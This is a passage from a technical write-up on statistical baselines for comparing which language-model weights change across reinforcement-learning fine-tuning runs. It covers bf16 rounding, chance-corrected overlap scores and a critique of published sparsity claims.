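Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone does not explain the unchanged weights, partly because their software keeps optimiser states in float32, which lets small steps accumulate. They conclude that a weight still unchanged at the end must have received consistently weak updates. This argument has limits, because a weight of 0.02 that takes steps in random directions would usually stay within its rounding range for thousands of steps, even if each step were as large as any other weight's.

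Zhu and colleagues' stronger evidence is about which weights change. They found that changes cluster in certain rows and columns, and they also examined "principal" weights, the ones with the largest values in a simplified, low-rank version of each matrix. RLVR changed principal weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. When they excluded principal weights that were also small, the overlap with the changed set fell further. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained model steers training away from its most influential weights. But principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need more steps to change in bf16, so rounding alone would produce the same pattern.

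The experiment in which they rearranged the weights of some layers has a similar problem. In one version, they moved whole attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. In the other, they multiplied matrices by a rotation, which mixes the weights and changes their sizes. Both changes move the small weights, so if rounding were the cause, we would also expect the overlap with an ordinary run to fall to chance.

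Zhang and colleagues' work on Fisher information is better evidence that the concentration is real, because gradients don't depend on whether a stored weight changes. They found a link between high Fisher information and large gradients before training, and it also held at later checkpoints and for larger and smaller shares of the weights.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee a large change, though, because Adam's scaling can move weights with consistently small gradients just as far. Consistent with this, a 2026 follow-up by Mukherjee's group found that the choice of optimiser strongly affects sparsity, according to Zhang and colleagues.

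The changes that bf16 hides may still matter. In Gao and Gao's experiment, a single training step on 64 Knights and Knaves puzzles raised the model's accuracy from 17% to 84% with float32 weights. With bf16 weights, accuracy was still at 19% after three steps. The jump probably reflects a change in how the model presents its answers more than a new skill in logic, but it came from weight changes that were almost all too small to register in bf16. This result is hard to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' report of identical performance in the two formats, although they studied different tasks and compared models at the end of training.

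## Scoring overlap against uniform chance

Once every weight is classed as changed or unchanged, we can compare two runs using four counts. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, a math run changes 300 of them, a code run changes 200, and 120 weights change in both.

| | Code run changes it | Code run doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math run changes it | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Math run doesn't | 80 | 620 | 700 |
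| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

An overlap of 120 weights is large only if two unrelated runs would share far fewer. The simplest estimate, the uniform chance level, assumes that the weights changed in each run are a random sample of all positions. This is unrealistic because small weights are more likely to change in any run, but more realistic chance levels build on the same formulas.

### Scores for two runs

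The math run has density $p = 0.3$ and the code run has density $q = 0.2$. If each run changes weights uniformly at random and independently of the other, the probability that both change a given weight is $pq = 0.06$, so the expected overlap is 60 of the 1,000 weights. The two runs share 120 changed weights, so the ratio of observed to expected overlap is 2.

Mukherjee and colleagues report one-sided overlap, the share of one run's changed set that the other run also changed. With $M$ for the math set and $C$ for the code set, the two values are

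$$o_M = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M|} = \frac{120}{300} = 0.40 \qquad o_C = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|C|} = \frac{120}{200} = 0.60$$

The chance level for $o_M$ is $pq/p = q = 0.20$, and for $o_C$ it is $pq/q = p = 0.30$. Each run's chance level is the density of the other run. A longer code run would usually cover more of the math run's changed set even if subject had no influence on which weights change.

Jaccard overlap treats both runs alike. It divides the number of shared weights by the number that at least one run changed:

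$$J = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|} = \frac{120}{300+200-120} \approx 0.32$$

Its chance level is

$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq} = \frac{0.06}{0.44} \approx 0.14$$

This formula needs a proof because the average of a ratio usually differs from the ratio of the averages. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove it in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*. They consider only the positions that belong to at least one set. Under independence, each of these positions has the same probability, $pq/(p+q-pq)$, of belonging to both sets, so the expected Jaccard overlap exactly equals that probability.

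When both densities equal $p$, the chance level simplifies to $p/(2-p)$. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) used 20 randomly chosen sets that each covered 1% of a model's weights. For two such sets, the formula predicts a Jaccard overlap of 0.005, and the average across pairs was about 0.005.

The last score is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between the two sets when 1 stands for a changed weight and 0 for an unchanged one. If $s$ is the shared share, here 0.12, then

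$$\phi = \frac{s - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}} = \frac{0.12-0.06}{\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.33$$

Phi is 0 when the runs share exactly as many weights as chance predicts, negative when they share fewer, and 1 when the sets are identical.

The phrase "twice the chance level" is ambiguous unless the score is named. Both one-sided overlaps are twice their chance levels (0.40 against 0.20, and 0.60 against 0.30), but the Jaccard overlap is 2.3 times its own. A paper that reports only one-sided overlaps still allows the reader to recover the Jaccard overlap:

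$$J = \frac{1}{1/o_M + 1/o_C - 1}$$

With 0.40 and 0.60 this gives 0.32 again. The one-sided overlaps also provide a check for errors, because $o_M/o_C$ must equal $q/p$.

### How density limits the scores

Two runs can't share more weights than the smaller changed set contains. The shared share is therefore at most the smaller of $p$ and $q$, and dividing that by $pq$ gives the highest possible ratio:

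$$\frac{s}{pq} \le \frac{1}{\max(p,q)}$$

In the example, the limit is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The table shows what a ratio of 2 means when both runs have the same density.

| Density of each run | Chance Jaccard | Highest possible ratio | Phi when the ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 3.3 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 2 | 1.00 |
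| 60% | 0.43 | 1.7 | Impossible |

At a density of 5%, a ratio of 2 means that each run shares a tenth of its changed weights with the other. At 50%, the same ratio means that the two sets are identical. The two ProRL checkpoints have such high densities that their ratio could not exceed 1.57 even if one set of changed weights contained the other.

Ratios can therefore rank comparisons in the wrong order, even when all the runs start from the same checkpoint. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every word fragment. The ratio is 3.06 between a distillation run and the DeepScaleR math run, and 2.40 between two distillation runs on different data. But the first pair has densities of 17% and 22%, while both runs in the second pair have densities of about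 30%. Phi, calculated from the published overlaps and densities, is higher for the second pair (0.60) than for the first (0.49).

Jaccard overlap has a different upper limit, the smaller density divided by the larger. In the example, this is 200/300, or 0.67. The limit usually falls when one run trains longer than the other.

High densities also force sets to overlap. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, studied the same problem in ecology, where researchers measure whether two species tend to live at the same sites. They show that a Jaccard overlap of 0.6 can mean strong attraction between two species or strong avoidance, depending on how common each is. Similarly, if two runs each change 80% of a model's weights, at least 60% of the weights must change in both runs, so the Jaccard overlap cannot be lower than 0.6. An overlap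 of 0.6 would then be below the 0.67 expected by chance. If each run changed only 30% of the weights, chance would give 0.18, so 0.6 would indicate close agreement.

Analysts face a similar question in feature selection, the task of choosing which input variables a statistical model should use. They want to know whether an algorithm would choose the same variables from new data. In *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), Kuncheva proposed a chance-corrected score for this. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (2018), Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown examined 15 scores and found that several common ones, including Jaccard overlap, lack such a correction. Some of these scores rise with the number of variables chosen, even when the choice is random. In *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection* (2016), Nogueira and Brown found that Pearson's correlation, which equals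 phi for sets like these, had all the properties they wanted.

Phi is the best headline score for two runs, but one of its weaknesses is that unequal densities lower its maximum. At densities of 0.3 and 0.2, phi can't exceed 0.76, so a score of 0.33 is closer to the maximum than it appears.

Phi also counts weights that neither run changed as agreement. Mainali, Bewick and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets*, make a similar objection in biology, where two species may both be missing from a site because neither has ever reached it. For model weights, the result can depend on which parameters the analyst includes. Suppose the example model had another 1,000 weights that training could not change. Including them would raise phi from 0.33 to 0.42 and the ratio from 2 to 4. The Jaccard overlap would stay at 0.32, but its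 chance level would fall from 0.14 to 0.06. Every comparison should therefore cover the same parameters and leave out any that the training software froze.

The log odds ratio, which Mainali, Slud and colleagues recommend, can take any value at any pair of densities, so it is a useful second score when densities differ greatly. In the example, the code run changed 120 of the 300 weights that the math run changed, which gives odds of 120 to 180. Among the other 700 weights, the odds were 80 to 620. The first odds are about 5.17 times the second, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1.64. The score still depends on which parameters the analyst includes.

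Whatever the headline score, a paper should also publish both densities, the number of shared weights, and the total number of weights. Readers can calculate all the other scores from these.

### The core of three runs

When a logic run is added, the weights that all three runs change form the math-code-logic core. If $r$ is the density of the logic run, the uniform chance level for the core is $pqr$. Suppose the logic run changes 250 of the 1,000 weights. The core expected by chance is then $0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.015$ of the weights, or 15 weights.

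Agreement between pairs of runs can produce a core well above 15, so a core that large does not necessarily show that some weights serve all three subjects. The core could be that large if, for example, every pair shared twice as many weights as chance predicts.

| Pair | Shared by chance | Shared in the example | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math and code | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Math and logic | 75 | 150 | 75 |
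| Code and logic | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The code run changed 200 weights and shares 120 of them with math and 100 with logic. These overlaps add up to 220, which is 20 more than the code run changed, so at least 20 weights must belong to all three sets. Even this minimum is larger than the core size expected from $pqr$.

A better chance level takes the overlaps between pairs as given. It starts with the 15 weights that chance predicts and adds each pair's excess multiplied by the density of the remaining run:

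$$15 + 0.25 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 75 + 0.3 \times 50 = 60$$

Written with shares, where $s_{MC}$ is the share of weights that both the math and the code run changed, and so on, the expected core is

$$r\,s_{MC} + q\,s_{ML} + p\,s_{CL} - 2pqr$$

A core of 60 is four times the uniform chance level, but the pairwise overlaps fully account for it. The difference between the observed core and the value expected from those overlaps is the Lancaster interaction, which *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) sets out for three variables. The interaction is zero if the weights changed by any one run are independent of those changed by the other two, but a value of zero doesn't prove that any run is independent. *Interaction Measures, Partition Lattices and Kernel Tests for High-Order Interactions* (2023) also notes that three variables can fail a test of joint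 independence without any three-way interaction.

Another statistical definition of "no three-way effect" requires the odds ratio between math and code to be the same for weights that the logic run changed and weights it didn't. Under that definition the expected core is about 78, so a core of 70 would be above one expectation and below the other. Only a core clearly above both would be worth interpreting.

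Even then, shared reasoning machinery need not be the explanation. Random selection would produce exactly the numbers in this example, on average, if only 500 of the 1,000 weights could change. If only 400 could change, three random runs with the same densities would have an expected core of about 94, while the Lancaster expectation, based on the overlaps between pairs, would be 82.5. A core can therefore exceed the Lancaster expectation just because some weights are easier to change than others.

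With more than three runs, we can count how many runs changed each weight. Zhu and colleagues map this count, as a share of all runs, for five public checkpoints, and call it the consensus ratio. If each run had changed the same number of weights but at random, 4.7% of the weights would have changed in all five runs, which is about 70 million weights in a model with 1.5 billion. Chance alone can therefore produce a large number of weights common to all five runs.

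Nogueira and colleagues' own score measures chance-corrected agreement across any number of sets. It is about 0.32 for the three runs in the example. Because the score depends only on the densities and the average overlap between pairs, it would be the same whether the core contained 20 weights or 100. The analyst therefore has to report the core separately.

### Why the number of weights doesn't reduce the uncertainty

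A standard significance test asks how often random selection would produce an overlap at least as large as the observed one. For two sets of fixed size, the number of shared weights follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured balls from a bag without putting them back. Its standard deviation for a model with $N$ weights is approximately

$$\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

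With a billion weights and densities of 0.3, the expected number of shared weights is 90 million and the standard deviation is about 6,600. An overlap 0.1% above chance would have 90,000 extra shared weights, which is more than 13 standard deviations. The test would reject chance with near certainty, although phi would be only 0.0004. The Jaccard overlap would typically vary by about 0.00001 around its chance level of 0.18, according to Chung and colleagues' large-sample formula.

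*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) applies the same kind of test to sets of only ten attention heads and finds that even moderate Jaccard overlaps are highly significant. With a billion weights, practically any departure from uniform chance is significant, including the one that number format causes.

The test also treats every weight as a separate piece of evidence, although weights in the same matrix don't change independently. For each token, the gradient on a weight is the product of one number shared by its whole row and another shared by its whole column. A large value for one row can therefore move thousands of weights together, which is consistent with the stripes that Zhu and colleagues found in the changed sets. There are far fewer independent pieces of evidence than weights, but nobody knows how many fewer.

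Correcting for these dependencies would not fix the main problem. The comparison is meant to describe math and code training in general, but it includes only one run of each. A different seed might have produced a higher or lower overlap. Measuring more weights can't show how much the overlap varies between seeds, because all the weights come from the same two runs.

The independent units are therefore runs. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), which compares the internal circuits of different models, follows this principle in some of its results by using the number of checkpoint pairs as the sample size. Some of these comparisons have one pair and others have three, although each pair supplies many entries. Nogueira and colleagues also estimate uncertainty from repeated selections and don't assume that the items are independent. Their confidence intervals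 need many repeats, though, and two or three runs per subject are too few.

A permutation test suits small numbers of runs better. The basic set from earlier has two runs each on math, code and logic. The analyst calculates phi for every pair of runs, then subtracts the average for different-subject pairs from the average for same-subject pairs. The analyst repeats the subtraction for each of the 15 ways to split six runs into three pairs. If subject has no effect and all the runs use the same settings, the true split is no more likely than any other to give the largest difference. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/15, or about 0.067.

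Four math runs and four code runs would be more informative. Eight runs can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/35, or about 0.029. The 16 math-code pairs are not independent measurements, because each run appears in four of them and an unusual run would shift all four.

The control run should also be repeated, because even if subject had no effect, a single control run would have the lowest average overlap of the seven runs one time in seven. An analyst who can do only a few extra runs should use some of them for a second and third control.

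### Why to score each matrix before pooling

The overlap formulas assume one density per run, but density can vary between a model's matrices. If both runs change more weights in the same matrices, the overlap pooled across all matrices will be higher than the formulas predict, even when the changed weights are random within each matrix.

Suppose the 1,000 weights form two matrices of 500 each. The runs have the same total densities as before, but most of the changes are in the first matrix.

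| Matrix | Weights | Changed by math | Changed by code | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 250 | 160 | 80 |
| Second | 500 | 50 | 40 | 4 |
| Pooled as one | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 60 |

Random selection within each matrix would produce 84 shared weights on average, but the pooled formula predicts only 60. Pooling first would therefore give a ratio of 1.4, a Jaccard overlap of 0.20 against a chance level of 0.14, and a phi of 0.13, even though the runs concentrate their changes in the same matrix and have nothing else in common.

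In general, if matrix $k$ contains $n_k$ of the model's $N$ weights and the two runs have densities $p_k$ and $q_k$ in it, the expected shared share is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,p_k q_k = pq + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - p)(q_k - q)$$

The last term is the error from pooling. It is positive when the two runs concentrate their changes in the same matrices, negative when they concentrate them in different ones, and zero when at least one run has the same density in every matrix.

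To correct this, the analyst should calculate the expected number of shared weights for each matrix, add these numbers up, and compare the sum with the number the runs actually share. In the original example, the 120 shared weights would then be 1.4 times the expected 84 instead of twice the expected 60. The analyst should also calculate phi for each matrix and average the results in proportion to matrix size, because a simple average would give a small attention matrix as much influence as a much larger matrix elsewhere in the layer.

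The correction for differences between matrices may be small in practice. Zhu and colleagues score each matrix separately, and within one block of their 1.5-billion-weight model the chance Jaccard level ranges from 0.373 to 0.467. If all their runs had the same density in any given matrix, the densities at those two extremes would be about 54% and 64%. Differences of that size would raise the expected number of shared weights by well under 1%. The correction could be larger across a whole model, especially if the analysis includes parameter groups that hardly change.

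The same error can arise inside a single matrix. If the two matrices in the example were the top and bottom halves of one matrix, the calculation would be identical, but scoring each matrix separately would no longer correct the error. Changes cluster in certain rows and columns, so a score above uniform chance within one matrix may only mean that both runs' changes cluster in the same ones.

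## Chance levels that account for the starting model

Uniform chance is too low a baseline because, in every run, bf16 rounding makes small weights more likely than large ones to register a change. Suppose half of a model's weights are small and half are large, and each run changes 50% of the small ones and 10% of the large ones, or 30% of the model. Two unrelated runs would both change 25% of the small weights and 1% of the large ones, an overlap of 13% of the model. Uniform chance would predict only 9%.

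The uniform formula predicts that both runs change 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the weights. One-sided overlap is 0.43 rather than the predicted 0.30, and Jaccard overlap is 0.28 rather than 0.18. Anyone who used uniform chance would report 44% more shared weights than expected, although the excess arises only because small weights change easily in both runs.

Mukherjee et al. and Zhu et al. both compare their overlaps with uniform chance. A fairer chance level has to include any overlap that runs would show just because they start from the same checkpoint.

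### Matching weights by size

The magnitude-matched chance level sorts the weights into bins by their size in the starting checkpoint and assumes random selection only within each bin. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the model's $N$ weights, and the two runs change shares $p_b$ and $q_b$ of them, the expected shared share is

$$s_{\text{match}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,p_b\,q_b$$

The formula is the same as the one for scoring each matrix separately, with bins in place of matrices. An analyst can combine the two methods by sorting the weights within each matrix into bins.

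The bf16 exponent is a natural choice of bin, since nearly all weights with the same exponent have to move the same distance before their stored value changes. Much finer bins can hide real agreement between runs. If a bin contains a single weight, both rates are either 0 or 1, so the expected overlap always equals the observed overlap.

The effect of the matching depends on the model's weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* lists weight magnitudes for five models, with medians from 0.0098 in Gemma-3-4B to 0.0177 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 90% of the weights have magnitudes between 0.0016 and 0.0557. A normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.026 approximates the figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

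Now suppose that a run moves every weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.0001, about a hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, and that the amount doesn't depend on the weight's size. Rounding alone then produces these rates of change:

| Starting size | Share of weights | Movement needed | Share that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.0625 | 2% | 0.000244 or more | 2% |
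| 0.0313 to 0.0625 | 22% | 0.000122 | 23% |
| 0.0156 to 0.0313 | 32% | 0.000061 | 55% |
| 0.0078 to 0.0156 | 21% | 0.000031 | 76% |
| 0.0039 to 0.0078 | 12% | 0.000015 | 88% |
| Below 0.0039 | 12% | 0.000008 or less | 96% |

Such a run changes about 60% of the model. Two independent runs of this kind have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.56, while the uniform formula gives 0.43. In one block of a related 1.5-billion-weight model, Zhu and colleagues measured average overlaps of 0.55 to 0.60 against uniform levels of 0.37 to 0.47. Weight size could therefore account for most of the excess they found.

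This calculation is rough, and its weakest assumption is that all weights move about equally far. This is reasonable for a single step, because under Adam's scaling a steady gradient moves a weight by about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. Over a whole run, the distance also depends on how consistently the gradient points in one direction, which may vary between weights. If the same weights have the most consistent gradients in every run, the true overlap will be higher than 0.56, but if those weights differ between runs, a weight's size will matter less than the table implies and the matched level will be lower.

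Measuring $p_b$ and $q_b$ directly requires only the starting checkpoint and the two trained checkpoints. It doesn't rely on the bell curve or need further training.

### Matching rows and columns

The changed sets show regularities in position as well as size. Zhu and colleagues drew consensus maps from five runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the maps of the 13th layer show stripes. In the query, key and value matrices, which prepare the input to the attention heads, some whole rows changed in most runs while others changed in few. In the output matrix, which combines the heads' results, the stripes run down the columns.

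The rows of the first three matrices and the columns of the fourth correspond to the internal components of attention heads. So the stripes seem to show that training changes some components more readily than others, both across heads and within a single head.

The stripes appear early in training. In a separate run from the same checkpoint, Zhu and colleagues calculated the share of weights changed in each row of the query matrix after 240, 720 and 1,200 updates. The peaks and troughs stayed in the same rows. The pattern across its columns was much weaker. They also saw stripes in runs from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

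Weight size may also explain some of this. If one component of a head has small weights, its whole row will change easily in every run. Comparing each row's rate of change with its average weight size would show how much of the striping is still unexplained.

A stricter chance level preserves each row's and each column's rate of change. The simplest version multiplies the two rates and divides by the matrix's density, but the result can exceed 1 in busy rows and columns. A logistic model avoids this. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the math run changes the weight in row $i$ and column $j$, and set

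$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i + c_j + m_{b(i,j)}$$

where $a_i$ belongs to the row, $c_j$ to the column and $m_{b(i,j)}$ to the weight's size bin. The analyst chooses these numbers so that the expected count of changes in every row, column and bin equals the actual count. After fitting a second model to the code run to obtain $q_{ij}$, the analyst calculates the expected shared share of a matrix with $n$ weights:

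$$s_{\text{row-col}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,q_{ij}$$

Without the size term, the same approach preserves rows and columns alone.

Stripes can greatly raise the chance level. Suppose half the rows of a matrix have a 50% rate of change and the other half 10%, and the same is true of its columns, so the overall density is 30%. If weight size is ignored, the logistic model gives a weight about an 81% probability of changing where a high-rate row crosses a high-rate column, 19% where only one of them is high-rate, and 1% where neither is. Two unrelated runs with these probabilities would both change about 18% of the weights. The chance level would be 13% if only the row rates were matched, and 9% if every weight had the same probability of changing.

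This stricter level can also hide the effect the comparison is meant to detect. If math and code both depend on a particular attention head, and both runs change its rows for that reason, their agreement on those rows becomes part of the row-column chance level. Comparing against this level therefore tests only whether the runs agree on individual weights beyond agreeing on rows and columns.

One solution is to estimate the relative row and column rates from several non-reasoning control runs and apply them to the math and code runs. Overlap in rows that change unusually often only in the reasoning runs would then still count as agreement above chance. The magnitude-matched level is the better default, with the row-column level reported next to it.

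### Small weights and principal weights

Zhu and colleagues tested directly whether reinforcement learning changes some kinds of weights more often than others. They selected a group of weights that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of a matrix and calculated what share of the changed weights fell in that group. If the changes were random, the share would be $\alpha$. When the group consisted of the smallest weights, the share was above $\alpha$, as expected from rounding. In the example at the start of this section, the smaller half of the weights contains 83% of the changed ones.

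They also looked at principal weights, an idea taken from research on supervised fine-tuning. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Keeping only the $k$ strongest patterns gives a simplified matrix $W_0^{(k)}$. The principal weights are the positions where the entries of this simplified matrix are largest:

$$|W_0^{(k)}(i,j)| \ \text{is among the top fraction}\ \alpha$$

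In earlier experiments, disturbing these weights sharply damaged a model's reasoning, so Zhu and colleagues treat them as a stand-in for the parts of the matrix where small changes have large effects.

Changes landed on principal weights less often than chance predicts, and less often still when small weights were removed from the principal group. Weight size alone can reproduce both results. In the earlier example, 50% of small weights and 10% of large weights change, whether or not they are principal. If half of all weights are large, half are principal, and four in five principal weights are large, then the principal group contains 30% of the changed weights, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Without its small weights, the principal group makes up 40% of the model but contains only 13% of the changed weights.

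A fairer test would compare principal weights with other weights of similar size. If principal weights still changed less often, rounding alone could not explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues compare the two groups across all sizes, so their result doesn't show whether anything besides rounding is involved.

The same avoidance appeared in models trained with reinforcement learning for web search, software engineering, online shopping and other tasks that require a sequence of actions, and in two models trained on human preferences for instruction following. These models have several different starting points, so they can't be used to measure overlap directly. But the results suggest that the cause of the avoidance has little to do with math or code, so we should expect to find it in any comparison between the two.

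### Limited policy change, geometry and rounding

Zhu and colleagues propose the Three-Gate Theory to explain these patterns. Its first part is that each update changes the model's behaviour only slightly. They measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities of the model's answers stay the same and grows as they shift. Some algorithms penalise this divergence explicitly, but Zhu and colleagues argue that clipping limits it even without a penalty.

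If an update $\Delta$ keeps the divergence below a small value $K$, the size of the update is limited too:

$$\|\Delta\| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the lowest curvature among the directions the update uses. Curvature measures how quickly the answer probabilities shift as the weights move in a given direction. The formula limits how far the weights can move in total, but it doesn't determine which ones move.

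The second part, model geometry, is meant to settle that. With a fixed limit on behavioural change, an update can go further in flat directions, where curvature is low. According to Zhu and colleagues, pretraining gives a model distinct steep and flat directions, and the strongest directions in each matrix tend to be steep. Reinforcement learning should therefore leave those strongest directions almost unchanged and make its changes elsewhere. Runs from the same checkpoint start with the same geometry, so they should all favour the same regions.

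The third part is rounding, which hides small changes and makes the favoured regions look like a sparse set.

The measurements of whole matrices agree with the second part. In models based on Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning barely altered the largest singular values or rotated the patterns that go with them, while supervised fine-tuning altered both much more. But the mathematics behind this applies to any small update. No singular value can change by more than the size of the update:

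$$|\sigma_k(W_+) - \sigma_k(W_0)| \le \|\Delta W\|$$

where $W_0$ and $W_+$ are the matrix before and after. A sufficiently small dose of random noise would also leave the large singular values nearly intact. To show that training steers around the strong patterns, one would have to compare a real update with a random update of the same size and density. Zhang and colleagues also note that the theoretical guarantees depend on assumptions about curvature and the singular values.

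All three parts work the same way whatever the subject, so the theory predicts that a math or code run will overlap with an instruction-following run about as much as math and code runs overlap with each other. The remaining question is whether geometry affects where the changes occur beyond what weight size already explains.

### What the rotation test can separate

In their experiment with rearranged weights, Zhu and colleagues rotated the value and output matrices in layers 20 and 25, and also shuffled the attention heads in layer 20. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance only in these two layers, and they offer this result as causal evidence for geometry.

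The rotation leaves the outputs alone because its effects cancel. Write $c$ for the signal that reaches the output matrix $W$, so that the layer produces $cW^\top$. Rotating the value matrix turns $c$ into $cR$, and the output matrix becomes $WR$. Since $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix,

$$(cR)(WR)^\top = cRR^\top W^\top = cW^\top$$

Shuffling is simpler. It moves each head to a new position in the query, key and value matrices, and moves the matching columns of the output matrix with it.

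Since the model behaved the same before and after, the result shows that the set of changed parameters depends on how the checkpoint stores the model. It also rules out the explanation that training changes certain positions whatever values they hold, for instance because of a software quirk. Zhu and colleagues go further and conclude that the pretrained geometry is the source of the pattern.

Shuffling the heads can't support that conclusion. Adam and bf16 rounding act on each weight separately, so a model with shuffled heads should train as the original does, with the same changes in new positions. Comparing the two runs position by position then means comparing different weights, so the overlap would fall whether the original agreement came from geometry, weight size or shared reasoning machinery. Moving the heads back before comparing should restore the overlap, whichever explanation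 is correct.

Rotation changes the sizes of individual weights. For example, rotating two weights of 0.001 and 0.03 by 45 degrees gives weights of about 0.0205 and 0.0219. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the smaller weight originally needed about 4 steps in one direction to change its stored value, while both new weights need about 61. After a rotation that mixes all the components of a head, the places that held small weights will mostly hold weights of ordinary size. Rounding alone would then produce an overlap near the uniform chance level, which is what Zhu and colleagues found.

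Rotation also changes the training. Adam scales each weight's step separately, so mixing the weights changes its steps, even though the rotated model gives the same answers as the original before training.

Training two ordinary runs entirely in float32 would separate the explanations better. The analyst would rank the weights in each run by how far they moved and compare the top 30%. Rounding has almost no influence on this ranking. If the overlap stayed well above chance, the starting model would be affecting the larger movements in some other way. If it fell to chance, weight size and rounding would explain nearly all of the original excess over chance.

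Zhang and colleagues found a link between Fisher information and large gradients, which gives some reason to expect that rounding is not the only influence on which weights change. A weight has low Fisher information when changing it raises or lowers the scores of all the likely next tokens by the same amount, because their relative probabilities then stay the same. An analyst could match weights on both size and Fisher information when sorting them into bins.

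Fisher information depends on the prompts used to calculate it, so the analyst should use a neutral set that none of the runs trained on. Otherwise the chance level could partly reflect the subject of a run's training data, such as math or code.

### Weight decay

Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, each weight shrinks by the learning rate times the decay rate times its current value. This pushes the same weights in the same direction in every run, so decay could in principle make unrelated runs look alike.

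In bf16, weight decay is far too small to produce a large set of changed weights common to different runs. With a decay rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000002, each update removes 0.00002% of a weight, and 400 updates remove 0.008%. A weight has to move by 0.2% to 0.4% before its stored value changes, so decay alone would need roughly 10,000 to 20,000 updates. At most, it might change a few weights that other updates had already brought close to a rounding boundary. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* also reports high sparsity in experiments that used no weight decay.

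Float32 master weights are stored with such fine spacing that the decay from a single update changes almost every non-zero weight. Two runs with weight decay would therefore change nearly the same set of weights even if their gradients had nothing in common. This is another reason to rank float32 changes by size instead of counting every difference. Setting weight decay to zero in new runs avoids the problem.

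### Placing a result between chance and the ceiling

A chance level gives the bottom of the scale. The top is the same-domain ceiling, the overlap between two runs on the same subject. When all runs have similar densities and similar rates in each size bin, one number can describe where a pair of runs falls:

$$S = \frac{s_{\text{pair}} - s_{\text{match}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{match}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{pair}}$ is the share of weights the pair has in common, $s_{\text{match}}$ is the magnitude-matched chance level, and $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average share for pairs of runs on the same subject. A score of 0 means weight size explains all the agreement. A score of 1 means the two runs agree as closely as runs on the same subject do on average. The analyst also reports this score for pairs that include a non-reasoning control.

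Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and each run changes 300 of them, at the earlier rates of 50% for the small half and 10% for the large half. The uniform chance level is then 90 shared weights, and the matched level is 130. The other counts in this table are invented.

| Pair | Shared weights | Ratio to uniform chance | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different seeds | 190 | 2.1 | 1.00 |
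| Math and code | 166 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| Math and logic | 163 | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| Code and logic | 160 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| Control and any reasoning run | 160 | 1.8 | 0.50 |

The math and code runs share 76 more weights than expected under uniform chance. Weight size accounts for 40 of these. Another 30 also appear when one of the two runs is the control, so they don't require both runs to train on reasoning. The remaining 6 could reflect something particular to math and code. Logic shares 3 extra weights with math and none with code.

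The 6-weight difference between the math-code pair and the control pair doesn't depend on the choice of chance level. If the analyst used the row-column level instead and it came to 155, the scores would drop to 0.31 for math and code and 0.14 for the control, but the difference in weights would stay the same. The control therefore provides the most robust evidence about shared reasoning. Comparing the overlap with the chance level shows how much of the agreement is not explained by the known regularities of the starting model.

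Whether a difference of 6 weights is meaningful depends on how much the counts vary between seeds. If same-subject pairs ranged from 184 to 196, it could easily be luck. The score is also unreliable when the ceiling is close to the matched level, because the denominator is then tiny and a small error in any count can change the score from 0 to 1. In that case it is better to report the raw differences.

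Runs rarely have equal densities in practice. The analyst should then calculate the matched level separately for each pair and use a version of phi that compares weights only within their bins:

$$\phi_{\text{match}} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,(s_b - p_b q_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_b n_b\,p_b(1-p_b)\ \sum_b n_b\,q_b(1-q_b)}}$$

where $s_b$ is the share of bin $b$ that both runs changed. It is zero at the matched chance level. In the invented case it is about 0.35 for runs on the same subject, 0.21 for math and code, and 0.18 for the control, and dividing the last two by the first gives the same scores of 0.60 and 0.50.

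## Published overlaps between individual weights

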